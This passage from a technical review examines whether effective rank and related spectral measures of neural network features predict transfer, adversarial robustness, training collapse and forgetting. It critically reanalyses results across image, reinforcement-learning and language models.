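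Effective dimension outperforms the simpler participation ratio almost entirely because of two settings, VGG-19 and EfficientNet trained with AdamW. There the participation ratio has correlations of 0.24 and 0.20, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for effective dimension. Over the other 14 settings, the participation ratio averages 0.81 and effective dimension 0.84. The extra computation for effective dimension therefore mainly protects against occasional failures of the participation ratio.

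The correlation for test accuracy is positive in all five AdamW settings, but ranges from −0.96 to 0.20 with SGD. For NC1, the correlation is positive in every SGD setting, but its sign varies across the AdamW settings. A developer who didn't already know the sign of the correlation could not use either measure to choose a network.

Each correlation is calculated within one architecture, so differences in width can't explain it, though they might explain correlations across model families. Learning rate and weight decay could explain it, because these correlations, unlike the OLMo study by Kulkarni and colleagues, don't control for them. The markers may still help predict failure, but a developer who knows the training settings might predict it equally well from those.

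A higher dimension suggests better transfer only among networks that already classify familiar images about equally well, since untrained networks have a very high dimension but transfer poorly.

### Choosing between two releases of a network

Public model collections often offer several sets of weights for one architecture, and people usually pick the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures from PyTorch's collection, each with an older release and a newer one that always had higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that one release would transfer better if its effective dimension and its utility on ImageNet were both higher by more than the sum of the two standard errors. Otherwise, they made no prediction.

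One of the RegNets shows the pattern the researchers were looking for. Its newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but effective dimension falls from 11.4 to 9.2 and utility from 0.935 to 0.908. A readout for identifying aircraft models reached 40% accuracy with the older weights and only 23% with the newer ones.

Across nine datasets, the rule picked the better release in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure matches a count over all 20 architectures, including those for which the rule made no prediction. On the same 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy picked the better release in 40, or 32%.

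A tougher baseline is to always choose the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The rule chose the older release for 13 of the 14 architectures. It was right seven more times than the baseline, entirely because it chose the newer release for a WideResNet, so its advantage rests on a single network. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets. On the two largest vision transformers, the rule was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

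(The paper's text mentions 15 predictions. The poster includes a ResNeXt that is missing from the paper's table, with 5 of 9 correct, which would lower the overall figure to 72%.)

The simpler measures did about as well. Participation ratio, numerical rank, NC1 and within-class distance, used alone or paired with each other or with the new markers, gave accuracies between 62% and 76%. Some did slightly better than the pair that Chou and colleagues had chosen. These percentages are hard to compare exactly because the architectures for which a marker makes no prediction differ from marker to marker.

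The choice matters less if the user retrains the whole network. When Chou and colleagues did this on photographs of flowers and cars, both releases reached similar final accuracy, although the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

### Corrupted images of familiar classes

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks, with their original heads, on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same classes with added noise, fog, blocky pixels and other corruptions. Here accuracy on clean test images was the strongest predictor, though it did not always work. The link between compressed classes and poor accuracy did not hold, and the correlations varied with the type of corruption.

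This is plausible, because a network that keeps only what separates its ten classes may still recognize them when the data is noisy. The information it discards is mainly what other tasks would need. In the OLMo study, too, ordinary loss predicted loss on code better than head rank did.

### Spectral decay and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to cause a mistake. As described earlier for the visual cortex, the worry is that slow spectral decay makes the response too sensitive to small changes. With infinitely many features, the response can even become discontinuous. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) therefore adds a training penalty that pushes the eigenvalues towards a chosen power law, with an extra penalty if they decay too slowly.

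Early work of this kind favoured an exponent near 1. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) tested that idea by training networks with a range of exponents. The best choice depended on the network and the task:

| Network and task | Best exponent for accuracy | Best exponent for robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | About 2 to 3 | About 2 to 3 |
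| Convolutional, handwritten digits | Lower values | Lower values |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Lower values | Higher values |

On CIFAR-10, the exponent that helped most with clean images differed from the one that helped most under attack. A developer would need to know the network and the task to judge whether an exponent is good or bad.

The conclusion can also depend on which part of the spectrum is used for the fit. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020) fits only the first ten eigenvalues, which account for more than 95% of the variance, because the spectrum drops sharply at around the tenth. But *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) finds two power laws within one spectrum and attributes the weak robustness of ordinary end-to-end training to the second, where the eigenvalues are small and decay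 slowly. A fit to only the leading eigenvalues could miss the second power law.

Computing an exponent requires no labels or attacked images, but none of these results provides a way to convert it into an expected accuracy under attack. The results are also poor evidence about fog or camera noise, because they all concern deliberate attacks.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone who already has a batch of shifted images, but no labels for them, can look at the network's predictions. Put the predicted probabilities in a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) uses the sum of this matrix's singular values, called the nuclear norm, to estimate accuracy. The norm is high when the predictions are confident and spread evenly over the classes. With four images, two from each of two classes, it takes these values:

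| Predictions | Nuclear norm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and all correct | 2.83 | 100% |
| Confident, with the two classes swapped | 2.83 | 0% |
| Confident, all in the first class | 2.00 | 50% |
| Equal probabilities for every image | 1.41 | No better than guessing |

The norm does not detect the swap in the second row, just as effective rank did not detect the coordinate swap earlier. Class balance is a more practical concern. If all four images belonged to the first class, the third row would have perfect accuracy, but its norm would still be 2.00.

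Such cases seem to be uncommon on the standard benchmarks. The paper reports that, for networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of bird species, the norm explained more than 94.5% of the variance in accuracy across shifted test sets, with rank correlations above 0.96. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) reports that the norm explained 97.7% of the variance on CIFAR-100 but only 73.0% on Office-Home, averaged over three networks. It proposes a gradient-based alternative that explained 87.6% on Office-Home with a ResNet-18, compared with 69.2% for the norm.

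If accuracy varies across test sets with a standard deviation of 15 points, a straight-line fit that explains 94.5% of the variance has a typical error of about 3.5 points, and one that explains 73% has a typical error of about 8 points. An error of 8 points would be too large for many decisions about whether to keep using a model.

*MANO* (2024) describes the task as producing a score that rises linearly with accuracy, using the network and unlabelled test images but not the training data. Such a score can rank test sets directly, but converting it into a percentage accuracy requires fitting a line on shifted test sets whose accuracy is known.

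## Following effective rank while a model trains

Most of the studies so far compare different models, or one model before and after a change. A developer could also measure effective rank every few thousand steps of a single training run and treat a fall as a warning. This would work only if the fall comes before performance drops and is rare in runs that turn out well.

### Falling rank in reinforcement learning

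The idea has its longest history in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Many methods train the network to estimate future reward, with targets based partly on its own earlier estimates. Both the targets and the data keep changing as the network learns. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) reported that feature rank fell during this kind of training while error rose. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre and colleagues (2022) re-examined this link and found it unreliable, except when rank had collapsed almost completely.

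Later work treats falling rank as one part of a broader problem called plasticity loss, in which a network becomes worse at learning new targets. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing a network that has already trained on other tasks with a freshly initialized one. Both train on the same new task with the same method. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are their starting weights, $O(\theta)$ the weights after training and $c$ the loss on the new task, then

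$$\text{plasticity loss} = c\big(O(\theta_{\text{old}})\big) - c\big(O(\theta_{\text{new}})\big).$$

The full definition also allows for deliberate changes to the weights, such as resets. A network can lose plasticity while still doing well on its current task, so the damage may show only when the targets change. In that case, effective rank could fall well before any visible failure.

Klein and colleagues list rank collapse among the symptoms of plasticity loss, along with growing weights and units that have stopped responding. They suggest that large, shifting targets produce unstable gradients, which make the weights grow and lead to the other symptoms. If so, rank and performance may fall together because unstable gradients cause both declines.

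Dead units, which output zero for every input, lower the rank directly. If 400 of a layer's 512 units are dead, its feature matrix has at most 112 nonzero singular values, so its effective rank can't exceed 112. But rank can also fall without dead units, for example if many units respond in the same way.

In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single copy of UniZero, a model that plans by predicting how a game will respond to its moves, on eight Atari games at once. It quickly mastered simple games such as Pong, but its scores on Seaquest and Chopper Command rose at first and then collapsed. At about the same time, the share of almost inactive units rose sharply, the feature vectors grew longer and effective rank fell markedly.

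These changes all happened at the same time, so they don't show whether the fall in rank caused the collapse. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition within the shared network, where gradients from easy games overwhelm those from harder ones. Pong stayed stable even though it shared the network.

### Rank-drop events in SADL

*SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied collapse across repeated training runs of two world models, LeWM and INTACT. These models learn to predict the results of actions in simulated control tasks such as pushing a block. Each has an encoder followed by a projector, like the self-supervised image networks discussed earlier. A penalty called SIGReg acts on the projector's output to keep the features of different images apart.

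The penalty can miss a problem in the encoder. The projector subtracts the average of each batch, so adding the same vector to every image's encoder features does not change the projector's output. At initialization, differences between images make up only about 0.01% of the encoder features' total squared size, and the rest comes from a vector shared by all images.

Sun and colleagues detect a "paired rank-drop event" by comparing a model with a reference run that has the same random seed and has trained for the same number of epochs. They pass a fixed set of recordings through both, divide the effective ranks of each one's encoder and projector features by their maximum possible values, and keep the smaller result for each. They then resample the recordings 10,000 times and record an event if the upper 95% confidence limit for the logarithm of the ratio of the model's result to the reference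 run's is below zero.

An event therefore means that one run has a reliably lower rank than another, even if its own rank rose throughout training. There is no minimum size for the difference.

The reference runs use a different implementation of attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. The standard and fast implementations do the same calculation but round differently. In one test, the first detectable difference was about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, in a gradient. In three such tests, the largest difference between corresponding weights had grown to about 0.06 after 100 steps.

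The table shows results for LeWM, with ten runs per trained condition. Rank and variation are for the encoder after one epoch, and success is the average over four tasks. SADL is an extra training term that makes the encoder's features more varied.

| Condition | Rank-drop events | Effective rank | Share of variation | Success, epoch 1 | Success, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 33.2 | 0.01% | 21.5% | – |
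| Standard attention, SIGReg | Reference | 17.3 | 3.9% | 32.0% | 48.9% |
| Fast attention, SIGReg | 5 of 10 | 14.5 | 3.3% | 31.9% | 40.0% |
| Fast attention, no penalty | 10 of 10 | 69.4 | Below 0.0001% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Fast attention, SIGReg and SADL | 0 of 10 | 52.7 | 98.6% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Sun and colleagues kept the success rates for this experiment only as group averages, so it is unknown how often these events accompanied task failure. With fast attention and SIGReg, half the runs had an event after one epoch, yet the group's success rate matched that of the reference runs. An epoch later, it was nine points lower. This is consistent with the events being an early warning, but both groups had started only about ten points above an untrained model, which left little room for a difference to appear sooner.

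Individual results are available for six INTACT runs without SADL. They report the share of variation instead of effective rank.

| Attention | Share of variation, epoch 2 | Success, epoch 1 | Success, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2% | 45.3% | 27.0% |
| Fast | 5.3% | 43.4% | 92.3% |
| Fast | 7.1% | 48.5% | 79.0% |
| Standard | 7.4% | 49.5% | 76.9% |
| Standard | 7.7% | 39.2% | 67.2% |
| Standard | 11.4% | 32.8% | 65.8% |

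The only run that got worse was the one whose variation had nearly vanished. Among the other five, runs with more variation always had lower success rates. The relationship changes again at the top of the range, where the runs with SADL reached a share of about 98% to 99% and a success rate of about 96%. As with Gulcehre and colleagues' result, only the extreme case is a clear warning sign.

### When collapsed features have a high rank

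The highest effective rank in the LeWM table, 69.4, comes from the runs that had collapsed completely. Their features were so similar that the remaining differences were mostly rounding noise. This noise spreads fairly evenly over many directions, which gives a high effective rank because the measure doesn't depend on the overall size of the variation. The rank-drop audit reports the lowest normalized rank, 0.005, for the same group, so the two calculations apparently handle the noise differently. It therefore helps to track the features' total variance alongside rank.

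Even without this problem, rank can fall while a model improves. With standard attention and SIGReg, rank fell from 33.2 to 17.3 in the first epoch while the success rate rose from 21.5% to 32.0%. But in an INTACT run with a different penalty, both fell between the first and fifth epochs, rank from 13.7 to 6.6 and the success rate from 55.7% to 24.8%.

Sun and colleagues also looked at where in the network a fall in rank starts. They recorded normalized effective rank about ten times per epoch for ten LeWM runs on four tasks each, all with fast attention and SIGReg. In 16 of these 40 cases, the projector's rank fell below half its own peak. The deep encoder layers never crossed that threshold later than the projector. They crossed it at an earlier measurement in five cases, crossed it at the same measurement in seven, and were below it from the start in four. In five more cases, only the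 encoder's rank fell that far.

The encoder is therefore the better place to look for an early fall in rank. But this comparison between layers does not show whether rank falls before task success does. Success was measured much less often than rank, so a short delay between the two falls would be hard to detect.

### Three phases in language-model pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank across the public checkpoints of two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They measured last-layer features on 15,000 passages of web text and found three phases. Rank first collapses during learning-rate warmup, when the model produces repetitive text. It then grows two- to threefold, before falling again as variance concentrates in the leading directions. Loss falls almost steadily throughout, so a fall in rank doesn't mean that training is going wrong. In OLMo-2-7B, rank rose and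 fell further late in training.

To find out what the models were learning, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest match for the preceding text in the training data and predicts whatever followed it. On questions from TriviaQA, 89% of these matches were no longer than five tokens. Pythia's agreement with the lookup model rose during the second phase, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mostly in the third phase. This suggests that the models learned short phrases while rank was rising and used longer context once it was falling.

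Accuracy on SciQ, the science test, improved in both of these phases. Over all checkpoints, it correlated negatively with effective rank in each of the six models tested, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. But rank and accuracy rose together during the second phase, so the sign of the correlation depends on which checkpoints are included. Accuracy also tends to rise with training time, so anything that declines late in training will correlate negatively with accuracy.

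The three phases appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Some of the smaller models saturate late in training, while the larger ones keep improving. A developer therefore can't use a late fall in feature rank to predict which models will get worse.

### Why rank might rise and then fall

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse. Its features $Z$ are a linear function of the inputs, and its scores are $ZH$, where $H$ is the head. Let $A$ be the matrix of prediction errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus 1 for each correct token. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent gives

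$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = -\eta A H^\top, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = -\eta Z^\top A.$$

If $Z^\top Z = HH^\top$ at the start, this stays true, and $Z$ and $H$ always have the same singular values. Up to a choice of sign, each one changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = -\eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i,$$

where $g_i$ measures how closely the remaining errors line up with direction $i$. A direction that is already strong therefore tends to grow faster.

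That alone does not lower effective rank, which stays the same if all the singular values grow by the same factor. Effective rank falls only if the errors align more with the strong direction than with the weak one. In the simulations, this happens after the model has learned the common tokens. It then has to fit the rare tokens into directions already in use, and most of the new variance goes into the strongest direction.

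The third phase occurred only when some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer features than tokens. If either condition was missing, rank kept rising. Rank also never fell when squared error replaced cross-entropy. Language models meet both conditions, but the analysis assumes that learning from one input doesn't affect predictions for another, which is unrealistic for text. The analysis offers a possible explanation for the phases in real models, and Li and colleagues describe their overall findings as mainly correlational.

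### Removing or keeping the strongest directions

If a late fall in rank comes from a few directions growing stronger, it matters whether the model relies on those directions. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance, or by keeping only those. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
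|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |

Removing the ten strongest directions made almost no difference, and keeping only those ten left the models close to guessing. These results show that the strongest directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for this test. They don't show that a typical weak direction matters more than a strong one, because the first change removed only ten directions and the second removed thousands.

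Li and colleagues take the result as support for measures that use the whole spectrum. It also shows a weakness of effective rank, which can change a lot when directions that hardly matter to a task grow or shrink. Suppose a model has 4,096 features with eigenvalues proportional to $1/i$. The top ten directions then hold a third of the variance, and effective rank computed from the eigenvalues is about 430. Removing those ten directions raises it to about 1,240. This nearly threefold increase is comparable to the rise in the second phase of pretraining. Yet in the real models, such a removal barely affected SciQ accuracy.

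### Comparing runs early in training

A spectrum measured early may still predict which of several runs will train most efficiently. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. They fitted a spectral exponent to a middle part of the spectrum, such as eigenvalues 100 to 200 in their 12-layer models. They compared the exponent at a fixed early point in training with the number of tokens each run needed to reach a target loss.

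Runs with a smaller exponent, and so a more even spectrum in that range, needed fewer tokens. The average Spearman correlation within a model family was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers. These correlations come from few runs, with at most six batch sizes per family in the 12-layer experiments and at most four in the 36-layer experiments. With four runs, a perfect ranking would occur by chance 1 time in 24. The best batch size differed between families, so the exponent could be more useful than a fixed rule for choosing batch size.

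The method depends on which eigenvalues and which layer are used to measure the exponent. Liu and colleagues moved the fitted range to eigenvalues 200 to 400 for the 36-layer models and 400 to 800 for the 48-layer models. In the 36-layer models, correlations were weak or inconsistent in sign at early and middle layers, and the strongest positive correlation was at the deepest layer measured. Runs with different batch sizes still had different spectra at the same loss, so the spectrum reflects more than the loss.

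A more even spectrum is a good sign here, but across Li and colleagues' Pythia checkpoints, higher effective rank went with lower SciQ accuracy. Both results can be true because the first comes from comparing separate runs after the same amount of training, and the second from comparing early and late checkpoints of a single run. The two measurements also use different parts of the spectrum.

### Rank changes after pretraining

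Li and colleagues also measured effective rank in Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that went through three further stages of training. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, which uses example instructions and responses, and during direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. It fell steadily during the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems.

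That last change can help or harm, depending on how the model is used. Li and colleagues tested the model on competition maths problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than its starting version with 16 attempts but fewer with 256. Lower rank accompanied better results from a few attempts and a narrower range of solutions.

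They also argue that the rise in rank during supervised fine-tuning makes a model less robust to unfamiliar data. Their evidence comes from a different kind of comparison on a different model, OLMo-2-1B. They took checkpoints with increasing amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. Checkpoints with more pretraining had a higher effective rank. After fine-tuning, they had a lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations, but their loss on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and responses, levelled off or rose slightly.

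Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two versions' answers. The Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9% with longer pretraining. They conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But a win rate is relative, so it could also fall if longer pretraining helped the AlpacaFarm version more. When they compared the Anthropic-HH versions with one another, those from later checkpoints did about as well as the one from the final checkpoint, so there is no clear sign that the answers got worse.

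Supervised fine-tuning raised effective rank in Tülu. In OLMo, longer pretraining was associated with both higher rank and less robust fine-tuning. Neither experiment shows that a rise in rank during fine-tuning causes the loss of robustness, and longer pretraining changes many things besides rank.

### Does high or low rank signal fragility?

The OLMo result links fragility to high rank. This seems to conflict with Chou and colleagues' finding that image-classification networks with a low effective dimension transferred poorly to new classes, but several differences in study design could explain the discrepancy.

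The most important difference is probably whether the network's weights changed before the test. Chou and colleagues froze their networks and fitted a new readout, which couldn't recover any detail that a network had discarded. A low dimension is a plausible sign of such a loss. In the OLMo experiment, fine-tuning changed the weights, which could restore missing details but could also damage existing abilities. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that heavily pretrained models are more sensitive to changes in their weights, a problem that frozen networks avoid. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks, the advantage of the higher-dimensional ones mostly disappeared.

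Chou and colleagues compared finished networks that classified familiar images about equally well and differed mainly in learning rate and weight decay. The OLMo checkpoints instead differed in how long they had trained, so rank rose alongside everything else that changed during training. If longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less robust for some other reason, rank would look like a warning sign even if it had no effect on robustness.

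The two measures could even move in opposite directions, because Chou and colleagues measured how much the features vary within each class, while effective rank on web text also includes differences between kinds of text. For example, two networks could each have 50 classes and equal variance in every direction they use. In the first, class averages vary along 9 directions, and images within a class vary along 20 others. In the second, these numbers are 49 and 2. The second network has a higher overall effective rank (51 against 29) but a much lower dimension within each class (2 against 20).

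The studies also measured different outcomes. Chou and colleagues tested whether a network could support a new task, whereas Li and colleagues tested whether training on one set of conversations carried over to another. In Kulkarni and colleagues' small language models, a high feature rank went with lower loss after fine-tuning on maths, so it may help with the task a model is fine-tuned on. Such a model could still do worse on other data.

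One experiment on the OLMo-2-1B checkpoints could test several of these explanations. A researcher could freeze one copy of each checkpoint, fine-tune another, and test both on the same unfamiliar tasks. If the frozen copies improved with longer pretraining while the fine-tuned ones got worse, the method of adaptation would explain much of the conflict. Measuring variation within each kind of text as well as overall would show whether the choice of measure also contributes to it.

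## Experiments that change the geometry on purpose

A measure can predict a model's poor performance without capturing its cause, as may have happened with head rank in Kulkarni and colleagues' small language models. One way to test whether the geometry is the cause is to change it and see whether performance changes too. If low rank harms a model, raising the rank should help.

These experiments have difficulty isolating the effect of geometry. Researchers usually change the geometry by adding a penalty to the training loss, which changes the weights and may also change what information the features carry. Performance can then improve for reasons other than the geometry.

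The penalty's purpose also matters. Some penalties keep a model's features close to those of a reference model, and others spread variance more evenly, whatever the features looked like before. These aims can conflict. Suppose the reference features have singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and a new model keeps the same directions but makes all four values equal. Effective rank on singular values rises from 3.36 to 4, but Procrustes similarity to the reference falls to 0.85, so a penalty on distance from the reference would discourage this change.

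### Keeping a fine-tuned model close to the original

Lin and Sun turned the shape term of their bound into a penalty against forgetting. During LoRA fine-tuning, they minimized

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \Omega(Z_0, Z_t)\big),$$

where $Z_0$ and $Z_t$ are the features of the original and current models on 32 fixed sequences, and $\Omega$ is their Procrustes similarity without rotation. They computed $Z_0$ once and $Z_t$ at every update.

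Their main baseline, called replay, adds the ordinary loss on the same 32 sequences instead. The table shows how much the loss of Llama-3.1-8B changed after 300 steps of training on TruthfulQA.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Replay | Shape penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| MMLU | 0.134 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| SQuAD | 1.337 | 1.191 | 1.054 |
| TriviaQA | 2.583 | 2.388 | 2.124 |
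| GSM8K | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Average | 0.843 | 0.764 | 0.681 |

The shape penalty reduced average forgetting by 19%, and replay reduced it by 9%. More than 90% of the shape penalty's gain came from SQuAD and TriviaQA. Replay did better on ARC and MMLU.

Replay is a weak baseline here because the 32 sequences come from a held-out part of TruthfulQA, the new task, whereas replay normally rehearses old material so that the model doesn't forget it. The shape penalty reduced forgetting on other benchmarks even though it uses the same sequences.

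The changes in geometry don't match the changes in forgetting very closely. On GSM8K, the penalty cut the bound from 49.7 nats to 1.3, so the features had hardly moved from their original positions, but forgetting fell by only 28%. On ARC, replay barely changed the similarity (0.918 instead of 0.916) but reduced forgetting more than the shape penalty did.

Lin and Sun also tried methods that restrict changes to the weights. L2-SP penalizes the squared distance from the starting weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but penalizes changes more heavily for parameters it estimates to be important. For layer freezing, they trained only the top 16 of the model's 32 layers. These results are averages over three random seeds. A lower loss on TruthfulQA means the model learned the new task better.

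| Method | Average forgetting | Loss on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Shape penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| Layer freezing | 0.404 | 0.924 |

The shape penalty beat both weight penalties, which is some evidence that restricting the features works better than restricting the weights. But EWC estimated weight importance from the same TruthfulQA sequences, so it also had no old data.

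Layer freezing caused much less forgetting than any other method. The model forgot half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning and learned TruthfulQA better, though not as well as the shape-penalized model. Lin and Sun discount the result because of that shortfall, but a developer who cares mainly about forgetting might reasonably prefer layer freezing.

The choice of sequences made little difference. In twelve further runs with 8, 16 or 32 sequences, average forgetting stayed between 0.666 and 0.716.

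### When closer features did not mean less forgetting

The penalty was much less useful when Lin and Sun trained Llama on BBQ, the social-bias task.

| Benchmark | Similarity, no penalty | Similarity, penalty | Forgetting, no penalty | Forgetting, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| MMLU | 0.874 | 0.976 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA | 0.978 | 0.996 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
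| GSM8K | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

On ARC and MMLU, the penalty undid most of the change in shape, but average forgetting rose from 0.179 to 0.195 nats. It was even higher with replay, at 0.241 nats.

Lin and Sun's explanation is that forgetting on ARC and MMLU was small to begin with, so restoring the shape could not reduce it much. This doesn't fit MMLU well, because forgetting there was 0.35 nats without the penalty, more than twice as much as in the TruthfulQA run, where the penalty helped. It also doesn't explain why forgetting increased with the penalty.

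On Qwen3-8B-Base, the features barely changed during fine-tuning, with average similarities of 0.991 and 0.999 for the two tasks. The penalty made almost no difference to forgetting, which went from 0.263 to 0.270 after TruthfulQA and stayed at 0.112 after BBQ.

In at least one case with heavy forgetting, these experiments support keeping features close to the original. They are not evidence for raising effective rank, because the method penalizes making the spectrum more even as much as making it less even.

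### Earlier attempts to make language features more even

Attempts to even out language features began with word vectors. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2018) subtracted the average vector from a set of word vectors, then removed the few directions with the most variance. The edited vectors did better on tests such as word similarity. This method changes little besides the geometry because it involves no retraining, although removing a direction also discards any information it held.

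Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found that the word vectors of trained models tend to cluster in a narrow cone. They added a training penalty that pushes the vectors apart, which improved both language modelling and translation. The penalty also changed the models' weights, so the improvement might not come from the wider spread.

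In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) designed a penalty that can make features more or less isotropic. In contrast to earlier evidence, making features less isotropic improved performance on most of the tasks and models they tested.

### Similar ranks, very different recall

Santoso and colleagues tested whether well-spread features preserve the content of a text. Their networks read a corrupted sentence and produce a sequence of feature vectors, ideally one for each byte of the clean sentence. They measured recall, the share of corrupted sentences whose features are closer to those of the correct clean sentence than to those of any other sentence in a set of 40,000 candidates.

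One experiment compared training a network to match its own features for the clean sentence with training it to predict the clean text itself. When the features were averaged over each sentence, the effective ranks computed from eigenvalues were almost the same, 15.76 and 15.82. Under strong corruption, with the correct sentence length supplied, recall was 13.5% for feature matching and 98.8% for text prediction.

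The ranks match only when the rows are sentence averages. When each row is a sentence's single feature vector, the ranks were 15.76 and 33.04, a difference in the right direction.

The recipes differ in more than what they predict. The penalty that spreads out the features has a weight of 0.3 in the feature-matching recipe and 0.1 in the other. Both recipes also include other training terms, such as one that separates a sentence from its negation. Santoso and colleagues therefore call this a comparison of complete recipes. The comparison shows that rank can miss a large failure, but it doesn't show which training term caused the failure.

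A more controlled experiment uses corruption that can always be undone and drops the extra terms. All four networks have the same penalty weight, but the penalty acts on either sentence averages or single positions. The experiment measures recall under strong corruption, with the output length set to that of either the clean sentence or the corrupted input.

| Training goal | Penalty acts on | Effective rank of averages | Recall, clean length | Recall, corrupted length |
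|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the text | Averages | 55.1 | 99.99% | 97.5% |
| Predict the text | Single positions | 114.1 | 99.98% | 16.5% |
| Match the features | Averages | 5.4 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Match the features | Single positions | 3.7 | 0.7% | Below 0.01% |

This isolates the training goal much better, but the ranks are no longer equal, so neither experiment holds both the rank and the rest of the recipe constant. In the first two rows, moving the penalty to single positions doubled the rank without improving recall and made the network far more sensitive to a wrong length, so a higher rank is not always better.

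The last network in the table also shows the limits of repairing features afterwards. Its feature vectors shared a very large average and differed only slightly from one another. Subtracting the average, as Mu and Viswanath had done with word vectors, made the clean sentences distinguishable and raised recall on them from 0.8% to 100%. It did not make the features robust to corruption, and recall on corrupted sentences rose only from 0.7% to 1.6%.

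Training a readout did not make the feature-matching recipe work either. Santoso and colleagues froze one network from each of the original two recipes, trained a speech generator on each network's features, and transcribed the generated speech with a speech recognizer. For corrupted text, the word error rate was 99.2% with feature matching and 21.5% with text prediction. The feature-matching system did just as badly on clean text.

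The closest thing to a direct test of rank compares two text-prediction networks that differ in the weight of the spreading penalty. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the rank of sentence averages from 15.8 to 36.1. Recall rose from 98.8% to 99.2%, and the share of characters reconstructed wrongly fell from 23.1% to 22.5%. On social-media text, recall rose from 88.8% to 97.4%, but it fell from 83.8% to 81.2% when the researchers inserted many extra spaces. They trained only one network at each weight, so the small differences could be chance. The large gain on social-media text is the best sign in this study that spreading out the features can help.

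### A penalty that keeps rank high in robot control

Reinforcement learning is a natural place to test rank, because feature rank often falls when training goes wrong. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that learn to stand, walk and run in *R2R2*. Their main baseline, TD7, trains an encoder to predict the features of the next state. Reusing each experience for many updates saves data but can make the network overfit.

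R2R2 adds two penalties to the encoder's loss. One applies when a feature's standard deviation is below 1. The other discourages features from duplicating one another. For a batch of $N$ states with $d$ features each, it is

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2, \qquad C = \frac{Z^\top Z}{N-1}.$$

If every off-diagonal entry of $C$ is zero and the diagonal entries are equal, all the singular values are equal and effective rank reaches its maximum.

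With 20 updates per step of experience, the penalties raised TD7's average score over 11 tasks from 1.02 to 1.24, where 1 is TD7's score with one update per step. On the seven harder tasks, the average rose from 1.02 to 1.32, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. For a version of TD7 that normalizes the encoder's features, the average score over all 11 tasks rose from 0.88 to 1.10. For SimbaV2, a stronger system to which Song and colleagues added next-state prediction, it rose only from 1.34 to 1.38.

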